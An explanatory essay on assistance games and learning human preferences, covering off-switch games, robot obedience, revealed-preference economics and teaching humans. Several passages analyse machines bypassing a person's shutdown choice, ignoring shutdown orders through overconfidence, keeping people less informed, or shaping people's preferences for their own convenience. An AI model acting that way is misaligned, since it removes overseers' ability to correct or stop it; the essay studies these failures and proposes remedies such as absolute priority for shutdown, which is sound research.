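A person usually gives a machine many orders, and each one is evidence about what they want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order in every round and can follow it or do something else. They measured its obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its advantage, which is how much more reward it earns than a robot that always obeys.

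"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational. If the person never makes mistakes, every value of theta (the person's preferences) that fits their orders so far also makes the latest order the best action, so the robot has no reason to disobey. If the person does make mistakes, the robot gradually learns to recognise them and eventually follows only the orders that are right. For example, suppose a robot sees someone choose coffee twice and then hears them order tea. If it assumes a tau of 1, where tau sets how error-prone the person is, it should still be 73% confident that they prefer coffee.

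A more error-prone person eventually gains more from a robot that acts on its own judgment. But their orders also carry less information, so the robot takes longer to deliver that gain.

All this assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when it does not, and found that a less than optimal robot has some advantages. The optimal robot combines the orders with its prior beliefs, so its decisions can change if it has the wrong value for tau. A simpler robot ignores the prior and picks the theta under which the orders were most likely. Its decisions do not depend on tau, because changing tau multiplies every inferred value by the same number and leaves the best option unchanged. The simpler robot is also at least as likely to follow a person's first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of theta.

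Omitting something the person cares about from the robot's model is more serious. Suppose a robot considers only the taste and price of coffee, and someone orders a decaf that costs more and tastes worse. No theta in the robot's model makes this order sensible, so the robot treats it as a mistake and brings regular coffee. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

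Milli and colleagues designed a check for whether a robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever it thinks of them, then works out how many it would have followed if each had been the first it ever received. If it would have refused more than a few, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" until their models are better.

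### A rational person who knows less than the machine

A rational person may still not know something the machine knows. The original game avoids this problem by assuming the person knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps the person perfectly rational.

In the main example, a machine has some code that will delete a person's unwanted files. The person knows which version of an operating system they have, and the machine knows which version the code is for, but neither knows what the other knows. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

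| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Person has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Person has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, someone with version 1.0 will switch it off because they expect the code to be worth −1 on average. Someone with version 2.0 will expect it to be worth 2 and will let it run. The average payoff is then 1. In the best possible plan, the machine runs code for version 1.0 without asking, so it bypasses a rational person half the time. It waits only when it has code for version 2.0. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 1.75.

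Garber and colleagues proved that the machine can always defer if the person has all the information it has, and never needs to defer if it has all the information the person has. But giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a second example, the machine always waits when the person knows only the first digit of their version number. When they know the whole number, the best plan is for the machine to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person has less control. Letting the machine send more messages to the person can also reduce deference.

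In these examples, the machine's decision to wait gives the person information. Someone who knows the plan for deleting files can work out that a machine that waits must have code for version 2.0. Experiments suggest that many people do not reason very far about what others know, so Garber and colleagues also considered a person who ignores this clue. Giving such a person more information can make the pair worse off, and the machine may then have an incentive to keep the person less informed. It is not known how often such cases arise in practice.

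### Options that people cannot compare

Some apparent errors come from how a machine asks people about their preferences. Suppose someone is choosing between a flat near their work and one near their family. They care about being near both, but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If they have to pick one, they may choose the first flat today and the second next week, depending on what is on their mind. Neither choice is a mistake, but a machine that assumes a single scale of utility would treat the inconsistency as random error.

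*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* makes this precise by giving the person two utility functions, combined with a weight that varies a little each time they choose. Their choices then follow nearly the same formula as those of someone who makes random errors, with the most noise where the two utilities conflict. A robot that is certain of the average weight will treat half or nearly half of the person's choices between the flats as errors and will stop consulting them. According to the paper, the usual method of training language models on human preferences has the same fault, because it makes people pick one of two answers even if they cannot compare them.

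The proposed remedy is to let people say that they cannot compare the options, so that the robot learns several utility functions instead of one. If the person is rational, no other action is better than waiting under every one of these functions, even if the robot is certain what they are. This restores only part of the original theorem, because acting without asking may be better under one function and worse under another, which leaves the robot no basis for choosing between acting and waiting.

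### Whether the machine is right not to ask

Human rationality is what Rodrik calls a critical assumption of the off-switch theorem, because the theorem's guarantee fails if that assumption is relaxed far enough. The weaker conclusion that still holds is that an uncertain machine has a reason to defer to anyone who is informed about the action and whose judgement is more reliable than its own. The person's errors can be random or systematic, as long as the machine knows how common they are.

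If the machine's values for p and e are correct, it is right to defer less to an error-prone person. A car that let a toddler stop it in traffic would not be serving the toddler. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that machines should refuse some commands. For example, a robot guide dog should stay where it is if its blind owner says "go" at a crossing when a car is about to run the red light. But the paper also calls for a chain of command that allows the user to overrule the refusal. The off-switch game does not include this option, because a machine that disagrees with the person can act on its own view only by taking away their power to stop it.

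People need an off switch most when the machine's estimates are wrong, but the machine uses those same estimates to decide whether to leave the switch alone. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes machines that ignore a shutdown order because of an error in their own programming. Suppose a robot is 99% confident that its action is good, and the person errs 2% of the time. The robot expects to gain 0.01 per decision by bypassing the person. If the robot is overconfident and the true probability is 0.6, bypassing them loses 0.38. A robot that allowed for even a 3% chance of being this badly mistaken would wait for the person.

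Near the threshold, the machine resembles one of Akerlof and Yellen's firms. Its expected payoff barely changes when it stops waiting for the person's decision, but the person goes from having the final say to having no say.

By the same arithmetic, with stakes of +1 and −1, making the machine wait every time loses e − (1 − p), which is never more than e. For an adult who is wrong 2% of the time, the loss is at most 0.02, which is small in exchange for protection against an overconfident machine. With a toddler who presses buttons at random, waiting could lose half the value of the trip.

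Some researchers would therefore not let compliance with shutdown depend on the machine's calculations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Carey's paper on such failures, argued in *New paper* that compliance should rest on weaker assumptions. It might depend, for example, on one small, verified module working properly rather than on the machine's whole model of what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes giving the shutdown command absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the machine's task could justify ignoring it. The machine would consider its task only when choosing among options that comply equally well.

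That proposal assumes that people may be confused about the task but not about whether they want the machine off, though a toddler might well be confused about both. The paper responds to worries about the consequences by proposing to make stopping safe. Switching off an aircraft's autopilot is acceptable because a qualified pilot is there to take over, and a system without such a person can go into a fail-safe state. A car could similarly pull over when someone presses its off switch. A mistaken press would then delay the toddler by a few minutes, and the car could obey it at little risk.

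## From what people choose to what is good for them

Economists have traditionally treated what people choose as evidence of what makes them better off. Of the conclusions they drew from the rational-agent model, this one has held up worst. Assistance games depend on a version of this inference, because the machine learns theta from a person's behaviour and then tries to score well on what it has learned.

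The researchers who proved the main theorem below briefly compare their problem with revealed preference. The other parallels between the two fields are inferences.

### A consistent chooser

Suppose someone chooses fruit over cake, cake over soup and fruit over soup, however a cafeteria presents them. An observer can use these choices to rank the three dishes and predict that this person will choose fruit when all three are available. To conclude that fruit is best for this person, the observer must also assume that people rank dishes by how good the dishes are for them. Under that assumption, the person is worse off when the cafeteria runs out of fruit. If they would have paid up to $2 to swap cake for fruit, an economist can value the loss at $2.

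The premise that people choose what is good for them can fail even when they choose consistently. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, mention two of Dan Hausman's cases: people who act on false beliefs and people who knowingly act against their own interests. Someone may eat cake every day because they wrongly think it has no sugar, or leave the last piece of fruit for a colleague. Leaving the fruit is no great problem for an assistance game, because theta can include a wish to be kind. The false belief about the cake could mislead a machine about what is good for the person as easily as it could mislead an economist.

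### A diner who takes the first dish

Suppose Joe takes whichever comes first on a cafeteria counter, cake or fruit. An observer who infers what is better for him from what he chooses will conclude that it is cake on days when cake comes first and fruit on days when fruit does. If the cafeteria alternates the order, a model of noisy rationality will treat Joe as indifferent and his choices as random, though they are perfectly predictable. If cake always comes first, the same model will conclude that he strongly prefers cake. In both cases, the model's estimate of his preferences mostly reflects how the cafeteria arranges its counter.

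Real people show milder versions of this. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had just received a free coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at only $3.12. Both groups could go home with the same things. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another study, workers choosing a free snack for the following week were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they decided late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier.

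The cafeteria example comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argued that a manager cannot just give customers what they would choose on their own. Some food has to come first on the counter, and the order determines what someone like Joe chooses. A robot that lays out Joe's lunch has the same problem.

### Counting only unambiguous choices

One response is to rely only on choices that do not conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed that, roughly, x is better than y (written x P* y) only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

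To use the rule, an economist must first separate the options from the circumstances in which people choose. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The circumstances include when a person decides and how someone presents the options to them.

Suppose the counter also has soup, which Joe never takes when he could have cake or fruit. Then the rule counts both cake and fruit as better for him than soup. But it does not rank cake against fruit, because Joe sometimes takes each of them when the other is available. Similarly, if one person valued the mug at both of the students' medians, the rule would count the mug as better for them than $3 and worse than $8, but could not compare it with $5.

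Bernheim and Rangel proved that their rule never ranks options in a circle, and that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices ranks fewer options. Their rule gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference for a consistent chooser, and nearly the same ranking for a nearly consistent one, so it satisfies Simon's principle of continuity. But it is least useful for people like Joe, whose choices depend heavily on circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel accept this and advise economists "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

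They would remove some of the ambiguity by discarding choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they have looked only to the left, which does not mean they wanted to be hit. If Joe fails to notice the second dish, an economist could ignore that choice and look at ones he made when he had both dishes in mind. If he notices both and still takes the first, he has not misunderstood his options, so his choice would not be discarded on these grounds.

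Joe also cannot settle the matter by saying which of his choices should count. That would be another choice made in particular circumstances, and it might conflict with the others. Going by his most frequent choice would not help either, because that depends on how often the cafeteria puts each dish first.

### Correcting people's mistakes

Many behavioural economists have wanted a method that could rank cake against fruit. Their approach, which Hausman named preference purification, treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Sunstein and Thaler describe the ideal chooser as someone with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

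Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker turned this idea into a calculation. Their example is a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier answers to questions about risky treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers and then removes the parts of it that represent bias. Suppose an operation is equally likely to add 15 months to the patient's life or to take away 10, and the answers show a typical loss aversion of 2.25. If we ignore prospect theory's other parameters, the patient values the operation at

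0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 10 = −3.75

and would refuse it. If the doctor changes 2.25 to 1, the value becomes +2.5 and the operation goes ahead. The patient's treatment now depends on whether loss aversion is a mistake.

Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an inner rational agent, a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a psychological shell. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings, Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may find that nothing he knows determines how much health should count against enjoyment. If so, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever dish comes first. Correcting all of Joe's mistakes would then leave his choices unchanged and reveal no hidden preference.

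They find the same difficulty in Savage's change of mind about Allais's problem. Savage considered a third choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain money and changed one of his earlier answers to match. This made his preferences consistent, but someone who trusted a different answer among the three could have become consistent in the opposite way.

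Some mistakes are much easier to identify. Energy suppliers may sell exactly the same product at different prices, and people who choose a more expensive tariff have presumably made a mistake. An economist can rank the tariffs by price without knowing anything about the customer's mind, but has no comparable measure for ranking cake against fruit.

Hausman replied that economists can sometimes identify a mistake without imagining an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues answered that Joe's regrets may depend on where he is. In front of the mirror he regrets eating the cake, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret not having brought enough money to buy it. Hausman would have to explain why Joe's regret at the mirror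 should count over his regret in the cafeteria.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification in terms of structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. This defence therefore doesn't have to assume an inner agent. But Joe could become coherent by always preferring fruit or by always preferring cake, and coherence alone gives no reason to pick one over the other.

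*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to a choice between two principles. Some economists require that what is good for a person not depend on context, while others give priority to the person's own choices. Joe's choices depend on context, so a measure of his welfare cannot both follow all of them and be independent of context.

Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest kind of correction. A doctor who has to decide may adjust a patient's answers to fit a workable model, as long as the doctor does not claim to have found what the patient really wanted. A robot may have to do the same, but the basic assistance game gives it no way to represent this distinction, because the robot treats whatever it infers as theta, the person's true preferences.

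### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Even if Joe does have a hidden preference, his behaviour may not reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that there is no unique way to divide a person's behaviour into what they want and how they pursue it. In their model, a person has a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. All of the person's rationality and biases are in the planner. If the person's actual policy is π, an explanation fits when

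p(R) = π.

For every possible reward function, there is some planner that would produce π from it. Armstrong and Mindermann give three especially simple explanations that fit any behaviour. The first three rows of the table apply them to Joe, and the last two add the possibilities the economists were arguing about.

| Explanation | Joe's rewards | How he chooses | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
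| He is rational | 1 for the first dish, 0 for the second | Takes the higher reward | The first dish |
| He is perverse | −1 for the first dish, 0 for the second | Takes the lower reward | The second dish |
| He has no goals | 0 for everything | Takes the first dish by habit | Either dish |
| He prefers fruit but is easily swayed | 1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Takes the first dish he sees | Fruit |
| He prefers cake but is easily swayed | 1 for cake, 0 for fruit | Takes the first dish he sees | Cake |

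All five explanations predict the same lunches. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, so watching for longer would not help.

A helper that chooses the wrong explanation can do a lot of harm. Suppose each dish is worth between −1 and 1 to Joe. The worst mistake, serving a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1, loses 2. A helper that knows nothing about his rewards and always serves the same dish could lose the full 2. One that tosses a coin still loses 1 on average in the worst case. This matches a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann take from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever a helper does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

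Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The rational, perverse and goalless explanations need little more than that, so they are almost as short as any explanation can be. For example, a program can describe the behaviour and then add a line that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Reversing both the planner and the rewards also takes only about a line, so every sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple.

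Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation would usually be longer than the three simple ones, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

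*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this result, contrasts preferences with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, a physicist can use either. But a helper that maximises R and one that maximises −R will do opposite things for the same person.

### Circular choices in an assistance game

The basic assistance game avoids these alternatives by assuming that the human is rational or makes only simple random errors. The machine may therefore reach a confident answer even about someone who has no consistent preferences.

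Suppose someone choosing between two dishes takes fruit over soup, soup over cake and cake over fruit, but takes fruit when all three are available. Bernheim and Rangel analyse a pattern like this. By their rule, fruit is better than soup and soup is better than cake, but fruit and cake are not ranked against each other. An economist who has seen all four choices can still say that fruit is a reasonable choice from the full menu and that soup and cake are not.

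Now suppose a robot in an assistance game is sure that soup is worth 0 to this person, and thinks it equally likely that fruit is worth 2 and cake 1, or the reverse. Preparing a third dish takes a little extra work, so the robot offers only fruit and cake, and the person takes cake. With a tau of 1, the robot will be more than 99% confident after five such lunches that cake is their favourite. It has no reason to prepare soup, so it never finds out that the person would take fruit if all three were offered. No value of theta fits all of this person's choices, but one does fit the choices they make when offered only fruit and cake.

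*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* considers a machine that can change what a person pursues, for example through propaganda or drugs. If the machine treats the person's later behaviour as a sign of what they wanted all along, it has a reason to give them whichever goal is easier to satisfy. Likewise, a robot that found cake easier to make than fruit could put the cake first and conclude that Joe was getting what he wanted. A reader of the post objected that no AI could be expected to work out what someone wants if that person does not know. That is fair, but a robot that recognised the problem could at least avoid creating a preference for its own convenience.

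### Assumptions that restore the inference

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open that machines may be able to learn what people want. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions beyond observed behavior and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

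A small change to Joe shows how such an assumption can help. Suppose he takes the first dish 90% of the time when it is fruit and 60% of the time when it is cake. Let f be how much more fruit is worth to him than cake, and let k be the extra pull of whichever dish comes first. With a tau of 1, the noise formula gives

f + k = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 and k − f = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4,

so f is about 0.9 and k is about 1.3. If the robot assumes that the pull of the first dish is a bias, it should serve Joe fruit wherever the fruit stands. If Joe actually enjoys taking the first dish, then cake from the front is worth more to him than fruit from the back, and the robot should not interfere. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the robot needs the assumption as well as the data. With the original Joe, who always takes the first dish, even this assumption would not reveal whether he prefers cake or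 fruit.

The methods for learning biases described earlier also rest on such assumptions, and so does Bernheim and Rangel's proposal to discard confused choices. Some are much safer than others. Almost everyone would agree that the pedestrian wanted to avoid the car, but many would dispute that loss aversion is a mistake.

People face a similar problem when they try to infer an AI system's preferences from its advice. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model a system that may misinterpret the list of options before recommending one. Its recommendations can all match what the user would choose even if its underlying ranking differs from the user's. The user can identify the system's ranking if its interpretations preserve exactly which lists of options contain which others, which is again an assumption about how the system goes wrong.

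### Showing or telling

Instead of inferring preferences from choices, a machine could ask people what they want. The theorem covers this too, because speaking is also behaviour and a perverse person might say the opposite of what they mean. But it is usually safe to assume people are trying to tell the truth. A bigger practical problem is that they may not describe their preferences well.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods. It asked 267 people to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, and another received the person's instructions. Each then predicted 13 further choices. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, the copy with the instructions 71%, and a copy with no information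 about the person 65%. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal patterns like Allais's.

Much of the difference came from how people wrote. When Claude wrote instructions based on the same past choices, a copy of Claude that followed them was right 73% of the time. Past choices worked better for 46% of people, and their own instructions worked better for 28%. Of the people for whom one method worked better, 56% picked that method, which is not significantly better than guessing.

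The advantage of choices was greatest for people who often showed patterns like Allais's. But Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person later chose, so an AI could score well by copying people's mistakes. Savage might have preferred an AI that followed written instructions to respect the axioms. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that evaluation is harder when what people say differs from what they do, for example because of present bias.

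AI systems already differ in how they handle such conflicts. Ellis and Huang also gave models both kinds of information about each person. When the two pointed to different choices, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 49%. A developer who trains a model to favour one kind is in effect making a normative assumption, perhaps without intending to.

### When the observer has to act

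Armstrong and Mindermann call revealed preference the most explicit attempt to infer preferences from behaviour. They consider it an acceptable approximation in many cases, but warn that someone who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. Economists and designers of assistance games both need an assumption about how people choose, which they can't derive from the choices alone.

An economist can rank soup below cake and fruit without deciding between cake and fruit, but a robot that makes Joe's lunch has to put something in front of him. What it serves also affects the evidence it learns from. If it always serves cake first, it will see him choose cake every day and become more confident that it was right.

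The robot has some advantages, because it can watch one person for years, vary the order of the dishes and ask questions at different times of day. It could also use Bernheim and Rangel's rule, leaving out the soup without asking and treating the choice between cake and fruit as unsettled. But the basic assistance game does not allow for unsettled comparisons.

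## Designing rules for people who make mistakes

If a machine cannot tell what someone wants from their choices, its designer may be able to change how that person chooses. Economists do this in mechanism design, where they write rules, for an auction or a pension plan, that should lead to good results when people follow their own interests. At first they designed for rational people, but experiments showed that two sets of rules that are equivalent for a rational person can be very different for everyone else.

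Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention mechanism design once, as a possible model for machines that serve several people with competing goals. Applying its lessons to one person who makes mistakes is an inference, as are the other links here between economists' rules and assistance games.

### Honest bidding

In a sealed second-price auction, everyone submits one secret bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to someone. If the highest rival bid is $80, any bid above that wins them the painting at a $20 gain. If the highest rival bid is $110, they can win the painting only by paying more than it is worth to them. Bidding $120 instead of $100 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between those figures, and then it causes a loss. Bidding less than $100 can only make them lose a painting they could have bought at a profit.

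Bidding one's true value is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other bid whatever the other bidders do. A rule is strategy-proof if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone. Playing well under such a rule is less demanding than in most games, because bidders don't need to judge how rational their rivals are.

Bidders in a second-price auction do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, but many do not see this. In 1987 John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported that people in laboratory second-price auctions kept bidding above that value, and later experiments have repeatedly found the same. People did better in an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left. A rational person with a fixed value for the item would win at the same price in either auction.

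Even organisers can wrongly claim that honest bidding is best. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes how Google made this claim when promoting its auction for internet advertising, and credited "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory". Telling people that honesty is best may therefore not be enough, since people who cannot check the claim have some reason to doubt it.

### Making the best choice obvious

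*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposed a stricter standard. A strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative, with both judged from the first point where the two would act differently. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has an obviously dominant strategy.

The ascending auction passes this test. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder and the price has reached $80. Leaving now guarantees that the bidder gains nothing, which is also the worst that can happen if they plan to stay until $100. Once the price passes $100, they lose nothing by leaving because they can no longer make a profit.

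Bidding honestly in a sealed second-price auction is a dominant strategy, but not an obviously dominant one. Suppose the item is worth $100 to a bidder. An honest bid of $100 might lose and gain nothing, while a bid of $120 might win at a price of $10 and gain $90. The higher bid is never better against the same rival bids, but to see this the bidder has to compare the two bids separately for each set of bids their rivals might make. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who can't reason case by case in this way could still recognise it as dominant.

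Li's experiments supported the idea. People bid closer to their true values in ascending auctions than in sealed ones. Li also tested a rule under which people take turns choosing prizes in a random order. When participants had to rank the prizes in advance, more than a third of the games ended differently than they would have under honest play, compared with fewer than a tenth when participants picked a prize on their turn.

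Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, repeated the auction experiment and added three intermediate versions to find out which features helped. In the first, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a price clock rise. In the second, they bid while the clock was running, and in the third they also saw when others dropped out. Seeing the clock and seeing others drop out both made a significant difference. Bidding while the clock was running did not, although Li's theory implies that this is the change that makes honesty obvious. In a summary of the study, *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, they conclude that how people learn depends heavily on how feedback is presented. So the ascending auction does work better, but perhaps not for the reason Li gave.

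### Defaults and nudges

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. It should hardly matter to a rational person who can change it with a phone call. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a large American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, though they could still leave. The plan included 49% of employees hired in the year before the change and 86% of those hired in the year after, even though the later group had been at the company for less time. Most of the newer members also kept the company's default contribution rate and fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

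This should worry anyone designing a machine that learns from people's choices. Suppose a robot announces every morning that it will make tea unless its owner objects. If it treats silence as a choice of tea, it will soon be almost certain that its owner likes tea best. But the owner's silence may be no better evidence of a preference than the new employees' silence about their pension fund. The robot could treat silence as much weaker evidence than an active request, and its designer could also choose defaults that would do little harm to someone who never paid attention.

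Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves the options and their prices the same. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) compared nudges reported in academic journals with 126 trials run for governments by two American organisations. On average, the nudges in journals raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials, which covered 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, made worse by small samples. Hardly any of the government trials changed a default, so the gap does not count against Madrian and Shea's finding. It is a reason, though, to be cautious about user studies of assistance games, which have been far smaller than these trials.

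### Why the ideal human teaches

A second-price auction gives bidders no reason to think about how others will interpret their bids, whereas in an assistance game the human's best action depends on what the machine will learn from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game about office supplies.

Each paperclip is worth theta to the human and each staple is worth 1 − theta, where theta is a number between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers all values of theta equally likely. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what the human made, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

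Suppose theta is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. A literal human, who does the task as well as they can, makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that they prefer staples, but not by how much, and makes 90 more. The total is 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. A teaching human makes one of each, worth 1.00. The robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The teaching human gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

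The literal human makes one of each only if theta is exactly 0.5. The teaching human does so whenever 92 of their favourite item would be worth less than 51 to them. This happens when theta is between 41/92 and 51/92, about 11% of the possible values. Teaching adds 2.5 on average within this range, and elsewhere the two humans behave identically.

In simulations of a navigation task with 500 different reward functions, the robot also learned more when the human was teaching. A literal human drove straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was but little else. A human who was teaching also visited a second good area. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect experienced users to stop giving the efficient demonstrations that many learning methods assume.

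To teach well, the human has to predict what the robot will infer from each action, which is at least as hard as the reasoning people get wrong in sealed auctions. Li's work suggests that the robot could make this easier by showing, beside each of the human's options, what it would make in response. Someone with a theta of 0.49 would then only have to compare 92 staples with 51 of each item. Each option would lead to one certain result, so the best option would be obviously dominant.

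### Noisy teachers in the kitchen

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) combined teaching with noisy rationality. In its game, a human and a robot cook one of four recipes, and only the human knows which. The human, a noisy teacher, works out how each action would affect the robot's beliefs and the final meal, then chooses with the usual formula. The robot assumes the human chooses this way when it interprets the actions. The table compares how often this pair cooked the right meal with the results for a literal human and a robot that expected a literal human.

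| Human's noise level (tau) | Literal human | Teaching human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| 0 (rational) | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helped little when the human was very noisy, but a teacher with a tau of 0.2 did better than a perfectly rational literal human.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games. Earlier methods searched over every possible plan for the human, covering every goal they might have. The new method instead calculates what the human would do at each step, given their goal and the robot's plan. In a game with three recipes, this cut the time from over six minutes to about a tenth of a second. The method also works when the human isn't rational, as long as their choices depend in a known way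 on how valuable each action is.

Their solutions included subtle teaching. Suppose a sandwich needs meat and two pieces of bread, while soup needs meat, one piece of bread and two tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. A literal human who wants soup might add bread next, which would leave the robot unsure which dish they want. A teaching human adds a tomato if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that the human does not want soup.

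Malik and colleagues then used games with four recipes and three ingredients to test what happens when the robot's model of its partner is wrong. Each figure is the percentage of meals made correctly.

| Human's actual behaviour | Robot expects rational teacher | Robot expects noisy teacher | Robot expects rational literal human | Robot expects noisy literal human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
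| Noisy teacher | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Rational literal human | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Noisy literal human | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

A robot that expected a rational teacher succeeded 100% of the time with one, 96% with a noisy teacher, 74% with a rational human who did not teach, and 36% with a noisy human who did not teach. In Rodrik's terms, teaching was a critical assumption, but rationality was not as long as the human taught. The pattern was much the same in a larger test that added other kinds of noise and a human biased towards doing nothing.

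However, even the noisy teacher is an extraordinary reasoner, who calculates how the robot will interpret every action and only then chooses with some randomness. The table does not include people who try to teach but misjudge what the robot will learn, though they are probably the most common kind of bad teacher.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, who knew which robot expected to be taught and which expected to watch an ordinary cook. The robot that expected to be taught did significantly better only in the hardest version, with five recipes, but 10 participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that some people teach without prompting, at least in a two-turn game. Ten of the 12 had a technical background, so other people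 may teach less.

### When the robot cannot tell whether people are teaching

A robot that meets a stranger has to guess whether they are teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong guess does more harm. Let H₀ be the literal human and H₁ the teaching human, and let R₀ and R₁ be the robots that respond best to each. If U is the payoff that the human and robot share, then

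U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, and the last because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The middle one holds because H₁ is trying to teach R₀, and the proof assumes that teaching works at least as well as acting literally. The proof doesn't require the teacher to be rational beyond that. So in any game of this kind, a robot that expects a literal human and meets a teacher does at least as well as one that expects a teacher and meets a literal human.

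This ranking seems to conflict with one result in the kitchen. When the human was rational and literal, the robot that expected a rational teacher succeeded slightly more often (74%) than the robot that correctly expected a rational literal human (70%). A best response to the actual human cannot do worse on average, so the difference is probably due to chance.

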